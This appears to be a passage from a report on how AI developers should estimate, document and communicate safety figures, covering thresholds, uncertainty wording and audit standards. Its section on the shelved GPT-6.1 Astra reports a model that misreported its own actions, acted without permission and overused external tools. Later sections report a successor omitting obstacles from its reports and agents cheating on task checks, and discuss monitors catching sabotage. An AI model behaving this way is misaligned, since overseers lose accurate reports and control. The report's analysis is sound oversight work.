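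When an estimate is close to a threshold, the decision hardly depends on how much worse a missed crossing would be than a needless response. Anthropic's real figure in August was 1.97, against a threshold of 2. If its standard error had also been 0.3, the chance of a crossing would have been 46%, and action would have made sense as long as a missed crossing was at least 1.2 times as bad as a needless response.

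The rule gives strange results when the stakes are extreme. If missing a crossing were 10,000 times as bad as acting needlessly, the company would have to act at any estimated speedup above about 0.9, even though a speedup of 0.9 means that AI is slowing the research down. A bell curve is unreliable that far from its centre, and a developer that believes its stakes are that high should probably keep the safeguard on permanently instead of tying it to a threshold.

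### When a better measurement is worth buying

If the manager tightens security now, the company has a 91% chance of wasting $1 million. A perfect measurement would avoid that waste, so no measurement can be worth more than about $910,000.

A realistic new estimate is worth less. If the staff collected four times as much data in total, the standard error would halve to 0.15 and the threshold for acting would rise to 1.75. Judging by the current estimate, there is a 72% chance that the new estimate would fall below 1.75, in which case the company could leave its security as it is. Allowing for the cases where that would be a mistake, the expected cost falls from $910,000 to about $280,000, so the extra data is worth up to $630,000.

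A better measurement is worth little if no likely result would change the decision. With a best estimate of 2.6 and the original standard error, the speedup is almost certainly above 2.0, and even perfect information would be worth only about $23,000. Running more tests is also a waste if most of the uncertainty comes from the grader.

These values assume that waiting has no downside. If the company postpones a launch while it collects the data, it has to subtract the cost of the delay, and if it goes without the safeguard in the meantime, it has to subtract the risk. If a precaution is easy to reverse, it may be best to take it immediately, measure, and relax it later if the result allows.

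### What an internal estimate should carry

An estimate that was good enough for one decision can mislead the next person who finds it in an old slide. Eight short entries would prevent most of this. For the invented speedup, they might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 November |
| Model version | The newest internal model, with the research tools in use that week |
| Owner | The analyst who made the estimate and can answer questions about it |
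| Method | Rise in benchmark scores over 12 months, compared with the 12 months before |
| Range | 1.0 to 2.2 (95% confidence interval), with a 9% chance of exceeding 2.0 |
| Likely direction of error | Too low, because the scores of the newest model are incomplete |
| Decision it serves | Whether to tighten security around model weights this month |
| Expiry condition | A new model or major new tool in internal use, or 31 January, whichever comes first |

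The manager can infer from the direction of error that 9% is probably too low. Naming the decision matters because the tolerable error depends on the stakes. An estimate of 1.6 could be accurate enough for planning next year's hiring but far too rough to support a public statement that the company is below its threshold.

The expiry condition is the easiest to forget. Delaney and colleagues propose one for safety cases, which are larger documents that present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If something significantly invalidates the safety case for a model in internal use, they want the developer to send its regulator a comprehensive update within 14 days. They also recommend a report every three months regardless, because many small changes to a model and its tools can add up to a large one. An internal estimate needs a fixed end date for the same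 reason.

The method entry should be detailed enough for a colleague to find the weak points. For a staff survey, Delaney and colleagues would look at how the questions were worded, how respondents were chosen and how long people spent on each question, since very fast answers may be careless. They also ask for the strongest counterarguments to a report's conclusions, and consider false precision worse than acknowledged uncertainty.

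### How bank supervisors handle unproven models

Banks have long relied on models that nobody can prove right, such as those that predict how many borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve and another American regulator, the OCC, issued guidance in 2011 that set the pattern for later rules. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, which includes applying a sound model to the wrong question. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people with enough influence to get the model changed.

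The guidance allowed for cases where a bank couldn't validate a model before using it, for example because it had too little data. The bank was then supposed to document the problem, tell users and senior managers about it, and limit the risk with other controls.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The regulator expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by importance and complexity, and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system. If a model performs poorly, the bank can adjust its output or restrict its use. A bank may use a model that hasn't passed its approval process, but only as a temporary exception.

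An AI developer could adopt most of this now. It would list the estimate of 1.6 in an inventory, have someone from another team look for faults in it, and let managers use it for one month's security decision while staff gathered more data. Two parts would be harder to copy, because a research speedup, unlike a loan default, can never be observed directly, and because American AI developers have no supervisor who routinely inspects their internal estimates.

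### What reaches executives and the board

The developers' own policies leave more to discretion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company shares a roadmap of its planned safeguards with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining its reasoning about whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A decision like the one in the example couldn't wait that long, so managers would have to make it themselves, and anyone who relied on the reports would learn of it afterwards. Anthropic also says in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

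OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" means that some results might never reach directors. The board committees promised in the White House accord could see more of these results, but they will mainly receive reports on whether controls work.

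Developers may come to need safety documentation to train a model as well as to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that goal "aspirational" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

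### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes tried to use external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

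Managers had to weigh these results against each other. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness", and Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and getting it to persist when a task gets difficult. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes her statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and describes the decision as a delay rather than a cancellation.

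The public knows which two areas got worse, who vouched for the finding and what the company did about it. Neither news report gives a score, the name of a test, the number of cases or the level the model had to reach, so an outsider can't tell whether the model missed that level by one point or by twenty. OpenAI did publish tests of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for deception in coding, honesty when a search tool is broken, and obedience to restrictions, so the new scores could have been compared with those. California's SB 53 wouldn't have required OpenAI to publish the new scores, because the company never released the model.

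The evidence may well have been good enough for OpenAI's purpose. If the tests were wrong, holding the model back lost the company some sales and a few weeks. Releasing it when the tests were right would have given a very large number of people an agent that misreported its own actions. That outcome is so much worse that even a modest chance that the model had really deteriorated would justify the delay.

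Unseen evidence is also more believable when it leads a company to give up a product than when it supports a launch. But OpenAI also had something to gain from looking careful, because it had been calling for the industry to slow down and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it, an objection that better published figures would not answer.

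OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, but without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell how much better the replacement is. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so any error in its scores probably makes it look better than it is.

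### How estimates go wrong inside a company

Suppose the analyst in the invented example reports a speedup of 1.6, with a range of 1.0 to 2.2. A department head shortens this to 1.6, and the executives read it as "below threshold" and see no reason to act, even though acting was the right decision. The problem grows when executives receive several results together. If a company has three separate thresholds, each with an independent 9% chance of having been crossed, there is a 25% chance that it has crossed at least one, but the executives would see three results that each appear to be below threshold.

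Deadlines encourage people to choose optimistic estimates. A team that wants to launch could calculate the speedup in five defensible ways and report the lowest. If the true value were 2.0 and the five results had independent standard errors of 0.3, the lowest would average about 1.65. Real methods share much of their data, so the bias would usually be smaller, but in the same direction. Checking only the unwelcome answers has a similar effect, as in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. To prevent both, a team can choose its main method before seeing any results and keep the other methods' results on file. Managers can also compare old estimates with later, better ones, because if the last ten were all too low, the next one probably is too.

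OpenAI faced this kind of pressure with GPT-6.1 Astra. News that it had shelved the model came a day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched products in the past.

### Before an estimate leaves the company

Internal estimates can also become public. An executive might remember a figure of 1.6 from a meeting and mention it in an interview, and within a day it could be published as fact with no range, date or model version.

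Even figures that a company meant to publish can need correcting. On 22 September, 19 days after the date on GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Staff can correct an internal figure by messaging the people who used it, but a company can't reach everyone who has repeated a published one.

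The company could prevent most of these problems by re-checking or labeling every internal figure before releasing it. Re-checking means that someone other than the figure's owner recomputes it from the records and confirms that it has not expired and that it describes the model the audience will have in mind. Labeling means calling the figure an internal estimate and giving its date and range in the same sentence, because people who quote a figure seldom include details from an appendix. For example, the company could write, "In early November we estimated that AI had made our research about 1.6 times as fast, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.2." If there is no time for either, the company should leave the figure out.

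The rule has to cover interviews, investor presentations and employees' posts as well as official reports. Some figures need both a second analyst's check and a published range. Even if the second analyst also gets 1.6 from the same scores, the published figure still needs its range.

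## How should uncertainty be communicated to managers and regulators?

People who publish figures often leave out the range because they fear admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Psychologists have tested this fear in experiments and found it mostly unfounded for numerical ranges. Vague warnings do more damage, and readers misunderstand words such as "unlikely" even when the writer has defined them.

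Most participants were members of the public reading about subjects such as unemployment, climate change and COVID-19, so applying the results to a board or a regulator reading about an AI model requires some extrapolation.

### Does a range make readers trust a figure less?

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third group got the number with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

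Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) The range barely changed trust in the people behind the number, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations.

The researchers then showed visitors to the BBC News website different versions of a real news story on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the figure or the statisticians.

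The researchers also found that adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of a range, readers found the number about as uncertain as before. A reader may therefore react to "3% (1% to 10%)" much as they would to "3% (2% to 4%)". If the width could change a decision, the writer has to say so, for example by adding that the true rate could be above or below the company's limit.

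The main findings have held up fairly well. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement that the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or the source, even when the number was a forecast of deaths in the coming week.

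Some studies, however, have found that communicating uncertainty can reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes parallel trials in which a margin of error, combined with plain language, made information seem less trustworthy in Norway. The drop in the United States was smaller and not statistically significant. Readers may also prefer narrow ranges to wide ones, according to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. That preference would give companies a reason to report ranges that are too narrow.

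Some loss of trust in a number is appropriate. Someone who assumed a failure rate of 3% was exact should rely on it a little less after learning it could be 5%.

### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Many organisations describe probabilities in words because numbers can seem falsely precise. The best-studied case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. It defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10% and "very likely" as one above 90%.

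Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Among people who saw only the words in the text, the median answer for "very unlikely" was 33%. A table of the official definitions, which some of these people could open at any time, helped only a little. Printing the official range next to the phrase lowered the median to 17%, still well above the intended maximum. Across four phrases, it reduced the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

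In every sample of a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, people understood the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average reading of "very unlikely" as 41%. If people read AI reports the same way, they may be far more alarmed than a developer intends when it calls a catastrophe "very unlikely", and not alarmed enough when it calls a serious failure "very likely".

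American intelligence agencies have an official list of probability words that gives each phrase a numerical range. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the list on 924 people by measuring how far each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for the words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up did not help substantially, and in an earlier study cited in the paper, participants opened the linked table only one time in eight. A glossary at the back of a system card is therefore unlikely to help much, and the numbers need to be in the sentence.

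### Do experts and officials read the words differently?

At best, experts are somewhat better than the public at interpreting likelihood phrases. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists writing IPCC reports and found that their readings of the phrases only partly matched IPCC guidance. Wintle and colleagues note that weather forecasters are trained to link particular phrases to particular numbers but still vary in how they translate the phrases in different contexts.

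There is less evidence on officials. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because someone who misreads "very unlikely" as 30% has no reason to object.

*Lost in translation?* reports that Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's probability phrases differ from the official meanings much more than British readers' do. An AI developer that sends a risk report to several governments therefore can't assume they will all interpret "low" the same way.

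### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for how probable something is and another for how good the evidence is. The likelihood scale has seven phrases, each with a range of probabilities. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines a judgement of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) with a judgement of agreement (low, medium or high). Authors must also explain these judgements in the text, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

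Confidence is separate from probability. Someone who has tested a fair coin can say with very high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. That is different from knowing nothing about a question, so Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Authors should normally give a probability only if they have high confidence in it.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because it had become less certain. With a separate scale for confidence, it could have kept the likelihood at "very low" and lowered its confidence rating instead. It would then have been harder for journalists to report that the danger itself had grown.

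The American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), also separates likelihood from confidence, and it bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence. It requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. A safety report should similarly separate records from inferences.

| IPCC phrase | Probability | ICD 203 phrase | Probability |
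|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a 40% probability is "unlikely" on the American scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Budescu recommends replacing the IPCC's ranges with ones that don't overlap and that match how people naturally use the words. In a test on British and Australian answers, ranges derived from American answers raised agreement from 26% to about 40%. The American scale's ranges don't overlap, but in Wintle and colleagues'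 experiment, agreement reached only two-thirds of the possible maximum even with the numbers in brackets.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that critics have found the distinctions between the IPCC's scales unclear and their use inconsistent. Kause and colleagues cite research showing that some authors treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable. In their own survey, experts gave wider probability ranges for the same phrase when it came with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence". The experts let one scale affect their reading of the other, which is a good argument for the American rule of putting confidence and likelihood in separate sentences.

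Neither scale suits very rare events. The lowest IPCC category covers everything below 1%, so a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe and a 1 in 2 million chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", though society might treat them completely differently. A developer should give the order of magnitude as a number if it can defend one, and otherwise say that it doesn't know which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

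### Writing up an evaluation

For the developer whose model answered 12 of 400 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 5.2% accounts only for chance in which requests were chosen. Doubts about whether the grader missed something, or whether the requests resemble real attacks, belong in a separate sentence with their reasons. If the staff widened the interval to "1% to 15%" to cover these doubts, nobody could recompute it, and readers couldn't tell how much of the width came from a hunch rather than the small sample.

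A report should also distinguish "we found no evidence of sabotage" from "we found evidence against sabotage". A team that never looked could truthfully write the first, but the second requires a test that would probably have revealed sabotage. For example, 300 independent trials with no detected failures rule out failure rates above about 1% if the monitor catches every failure, but only rates above about 2% if it catches half. If nobody has measured what fraction of failures the monitor catches, the developer should write "we found no evidence of sabotage" and add that it doesn't know how much the test would have missed.

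*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) shows how to report a zero. Navaie found no independent verification in any of ten alignment papers and reported this as 0% with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8%. Readers can see from the interval that the practice is uncommon but that ten papers can't show it never happens.

Evaluators often know the likely direction of an error even when they don't know its size. "Probably too low, because we allowed only one attempt" is more useful to a manager than "results may vary".

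For some claims, no probability is defensible. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six levels of knowledge and what authors should report at each. The examples in the table apply these levels to AI.

| What the evaluators know | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to measure it | Whether the model has a hidden objective | The evidence and how far experts agree, without a probability |
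| Only the direction | How often persistent users succeed | "More than 3%", with the reason |
| The order of magnitude | Successful misuse attempts per year | "Hundreds rather than thousands", with the assumptions |
| A range | How much AI has sped up a company's research | Both ends, with a reason for each |
| A probability | Whether the failure rate exceeds a limit | The probability and the assumptions behind it |
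| A full distribution | The failure rate on similar requests | The best estimate, an interval and the extremes |

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled belongs in the fourth row. METR gave a range and explained its reasons, which was more honest than calling the range a 95% interval when no formula had produced its limits.

Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own assessments before discussing them. A team deciding whether a risk is "low" could do this in ten minutes. If the private estimates ran from 0.1% to 20%, that spread would be worth reporting to the board, whatever rating the team then agreed on.

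### False precision and the uncertainty register

In their reporting standard for models that developers use internally, Delaney and colleagues want uncertainty "bounded where possible", not just acknowledged. For example, a developer would write "the speedup is probably between 1.0 and 2.2" instead of "the speedup is uncertain". They also want developers to explain why they left out any type of evidence the standard lists, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* similarly proposes leaving visible empty cells in a standard table for medicines where evidence is missing.

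Navaie proposes an uncertainty register that researchers keep updating as evidence arrives. It lists their assumptions, the things they know they don't know, and the ways their conclusion could fail. Alongside it, they state what risk remains and what finding would prove them wrong. For the test of 400 requests, the register might start like this:

| Unknown | Likely effect on the 3% | How to find out |
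|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the grader missed | Makes it too low | Have people read the other 388 replies |
| Success after repeated attempts | Makes it too low for persistent users | Make ten attempts at each request |
| Whether the model recognised the test | Could make it too low | Use more realistic requests |
| How well the requests match real attacks | Unknown | Compare them with harmful requests from real use |

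A separate line could record that the developer would no longer consider its safeguard adequate if more than 10% of requests succeeded within ten attempts.

Researchers seldom keep such records, though they often admit to limitations. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's sample substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk. But in a separate audit of eight alignment papers, scores for structured accounts of uncertainty were close to zero. Both samples are tiny, and Navaie alone coded the ten papers.

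The two proposals are compatible, since Delaney and colleagues describe what a finished report should contain and Navaie describes a working document that could feed into it. They conflict slightly on numbers, because Navaie wants the register to quantify gaps in knowledge as well as statistical error, which could create false precision. An entry giving a 12% chance that the requests are unrepresentative would look rigorous, but probably nobody could defend 12% over 5% or 30%. Delaney and colleagues' rule of quantifying "where possible" is better. Until someone has evidence for a number, it is enough to state the direction of the possible error and the reason for expecting it.

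### One sentence rewritten for three readers

Suppose a draft report contains the sentence "The model refuses 97% of harmful requests and is safe." The 97% applies only to the 400 requests tested. The grader may also have passed replies that gave harmless advice instead of refusing. And "safe" is a judgement made without a stated standard.

Reporting a result as 97% rather than 3% also affects how readers interpret it. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both numbers.

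For the rewritten versions, suppose the developer drew the requests at random from a large pool and tried each one once. Staff have confirmed that all 12 flagged replies were harmful but haven't read the other 388. The developer plans to release the model only to a small group of vetted customers for now.

A manager needs the result, the main doubt and a recommendation:

> The model gave harmful answers to 12 of 400 test requests (3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 5.2%). We tried each request only once, so persistent users would probably succeed more often. We recommend releasing the model only to vetted customers until we have tested ten attempts per request, which will take two days.

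A regulator needs enough detail to challenge the claim:

> On 3 November we sent 400 requests, drawn at random from our pool of 20,000, to the release version of the model with its production filters on. We tried each request once. An AI grader flagged 12 replies as harmful, and two members of staff confirmed all 12. The rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of requests. The true rate may be higher, because nobody has read the other 388 replies. We have not tested repeated attempts or long conversations. We judge the safeguard adequate for release to vetted customers only. We have medium confidence in that judgement, and the annex gives our reasons and the strongest argument against them. We have kept all 400 replies and the grading rule for inspection.

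The public needs the same facts without the technical terms:

> We sent the model 400 requests for harmful help, once each. It gave harmful help in 12 cases (3%), and our automated check found none in the other 388. For similar requests, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. People who keep trying will probably succeed more often, and we are now measuring how much more. Until we know, only a small group of vetted customers can use the model.

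All three versions include the 12 and the 400, so nobody who compares them will find a contradiction. They describe what the company is doing about the risk, which readers can judge for themselves, without calling the model safe. A journalist who quotes only the first two sentences of the public version should still report the test accurately.

### Selective quotation and buried warnings

People with an agenda can quote whichever end of a range suits them. A manager who wants to launch can quote 1.7%, a critic can quote 5.2%, and both can cite the same report. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research that gives this worry some support, in which people's views on climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted ambiguous ranges. In their own experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range didn't widen the gap in trust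 between them and other readers. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment didn't measure which end of the range people believed.

Selective quotation is harder if the report always prints the best estimate with the range. Readers can then see that the data fit values near 3% better than values near either end. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range reduced trust in the number only when it was given without a best estimate. The company can also decide before the test which end of the range it will compare with its limit. If the limit is 4% and the company has chosen the upper end, 5.2% fails, and the manager gains nothing by quoting 1.7%. Leaving out the range wouldn't prevent selective use of the data, because it would let the developer make the selection before anyone else saw the figures.

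Too many caveats can also do harm. If every finding in a report has six, readers can't tell which caveats matter, and a clear warning may look like another routine qualification. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, and safety reports should do the same with confirmed failures. If one of the 12 harmful replies contained working instructions for a nerve agent, the report should open with that finding. It wouldn't need a confidence interval, because a single verified case proves that the model can produce such instructions.

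Developers can also cut any caveat that applies to every test, such as OpenAI's warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. OpenAI could instead have reported the number of cases behind its "0%", which would have been shorter and much more useful to readers.

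## Which figures should be audit-grade, and which may stay estimates?

Developers should publish audit-grade figures for what they tested and how the model scored. They can only estimate how a model will behave with real users, how much AI is speeding up research or how large a risk is, because nobody can verify those figures from records. But if a release or a safety threshold depends on such an estimate, an independent reviewer should check the data, method and assumptions behind it.

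No current standard settles which figures should be audit-grade and which may stay estimates. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which covers their working conditions and conflicts of interest, but NPR found no rules for what their reports must contain. The US government's framework for evaluating frontier models is secret, and Marcus writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that almost nobody knows what is in it. Eleven days before the White House accord, an official complained that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything", according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). The sorting proposed here is therefore based on how figures have failed when people checked them. Someone who weighs the tradeoffs differently could reasonably move some figures from one group to the other.

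### Five questions to ask about a figure

Five questions help decide whether a figure should be audit-grade or may stay an estimate: whether an outsider can verify it, whether a threshold or legal duty depends on it, whether the developer gains by misstating it, how much harm an error would do, and how much time and money a check would take.

An audit-grade figure must first be verifiable, because demanding an exact answer is pointless if no evidence could provide one. An outsider with the model's replies and the grading rule can confirm that it answered 12 of 400 harmful requests, but a reviewer can only judge whether the evidence supports a rating such as "low" risk.

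A threshold or a legal duty makes small errors matter, as with Anthropic's virology score, which was only just above the company's mark.

Developers gain from some errors and lose from others. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety documents for Google's model of that name, thezvi accuses Google of switching between two older models as the comparison for different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. Suppose the new model and two older ones are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. On average, the new model would beat an older model chosen in advance on half the tests, but it would beat at least one of the two on two-thirds of them. Over 30 tests, that is 20 apparent improvements instead of 15. Rechecking the scores wouldn't reveal this, because every score can be correct, so the auditor also has to check when and how the developer chose its comparisons.

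Statements that hurt the developer need less checking. Google also wrote that it couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching its threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google had little to gain commercially from admitting this, so readers have less reason to doubt it than a claim that the model was safely below the threshold. The wording is still vague because "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

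The cost of a check can be compared directly with the cost of the errors it might catch. Suppose a launch depends on the 3% rate, and nobody has read the 388 replies that the AI grader passed. Reading them at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, or $1,300 at $100 an hour. If there is a 5% chance of finding enough wrongly passed replies to stop a launch that would cost the company $1 million, the check is worth about $50,000. At the same 5% chance, a $300,000 outside audit is worth buying only if it could prevent a loss of more than $6 million.

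A developer that does this calculation for itself will probably check too little, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. That is the main reason to let someone else decide which figures need an audit.

### How common figures sort

Some figures belong in a middle category, which can be called audited estimates. These are still uncertain, but an independent reviewer has checked their data, method and assumptions.

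| Figure | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Audit-grade | Logs settle them at almost no cost, and nobody can check the other figures without them |
| Items run and excluded | Audit-grade | Counting is cheap, and dropping a few awkward items can change any score |
| Attempts allowed | Audit-grade | The same safeguard could fail 3% of the time on one attempt and 95% over a hundred |
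| Scores on a fixed test | Audit-grade | An outsider can recompute them from the replies, and thresholds often depend on them |
| Rates of harmful answers | Audit-grade for the requests sent; audited estimate for real use | Regrading settles the rate on the test, but real users send different requests |
| Incident counts | Audit-grade for incidents found; audited estimate for the total | A developer can lower its count by looking less hard |
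| Human-trial results | Audit-grade for participants, dropouts and scores; audited estimate for the help real attackers would get | Trials are too slow to repeat often, so outsiders depend on the original records |
| Staff surveys | Estimate, or audited estimate if a safety argument relies on them | Anyone can count the answers, but staff can misjudge what they are asked about |
| Acceleration estimates | Audited estimate | Thresholds depend on them and developers can gain by understating them, but they have no natural unit |
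| Forecasts | Estimate | Nobody can verify them before the date arrives |
| Overall risk ratings | Audited estimate | Releases depend on them, and a reviewer can test the argument but not the rating itself |

The top rows are the cheapest to check, yet published results often lack them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the start-up Gray Swan, which measures how often AI agents pass a check without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. One failure in 25 would already be 4%, so Astra must have attempted the scenarios repeatedly, but the article doesn't give the number of attempts. A rate of 0.8% could be 1 failure in about 120 attempts, in which case the true rate could be as high as 4.5%. It could also be 8 failures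 in 1,000, which would make a rate above 1.6% unlikely. (Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which is generous with only 25 scenarios.)

A score on a fixed test can be audit-grade and still be of little use to readers. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. An auditor who confirms such a score should also report whether the test can still distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

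Incident counts are harder to classify. Curi reports that in September, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI published a voluntary playbook for reporting such cases, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. A count of six can be audit-grade if the company has a written definition of an incident and keeps the logs. But a company that halved its monitoring might report three incidents the following year and appear to have improved.

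A second monitor can help estimate how many incidents a company missed. Suppose one monitor finds 12 incidents and another finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second monitor caught half of the first one's incidents. If the two work independently, the second probably caught about half of all incidents, so its 10 suggest a total of about 20. Together the monitors found 16, which leaves about 4 that neither caught. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kind of incident, so an auditor would have to examine how similar the monitors are.

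Human trials need a complete record of who took part. If 12 of 20 people complete a biology task with a model's help and 8 of 20 complete it without, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the developer then excludes four of the successful people who used the model because they broke a rule, the gap falls to 10 points. The exclusions might be fair, but the developer should have written the rule before the trial, applied it to both groups and kept the excluded results. Even with complete records, a trial of 40 volunteers gives only an estimate of how much a model would help a terrorist group.

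Forecasts can stay estimates if the developer keeps a dated copy. Nobody can audit a prediction of next year's attack rate today, but a board can later compare it with the actual rate.

### What auditing an estimate involves

An auditor would check an estimate much as a financial auditor checks a bank's estimated loan losses. For an acceleration estimate such as Anthropic's, which compares two slopes based on models' test scores, the auditor would rerun a sample of the tests and recalculate the slopes. Nobody can verify the assumptions, such as how to treat an unusually large training run, but the auditor can vary them and publish the range of results.

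The auditor could then state a precise conclusion while acknowledging that the estimate is imprecise. It might read, "The scores are complete and match our reruns. The company chose its method before seeing the results. Under assumptions we consider reasonable, the speedup is between 1.1 and 2.9." A board could use this to decide whether to act early. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to such an audit, except for the reruns.

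Some published conclusions contain no number. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development), and that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. An auditor would first need to know what "significant" means. If "no significant acceleration" means a speedup of less than 10%, the auditor could look for evidence that would separate 5% from 20%. If it means less than a doubling, the claim is much easier to support and much less reassuring.

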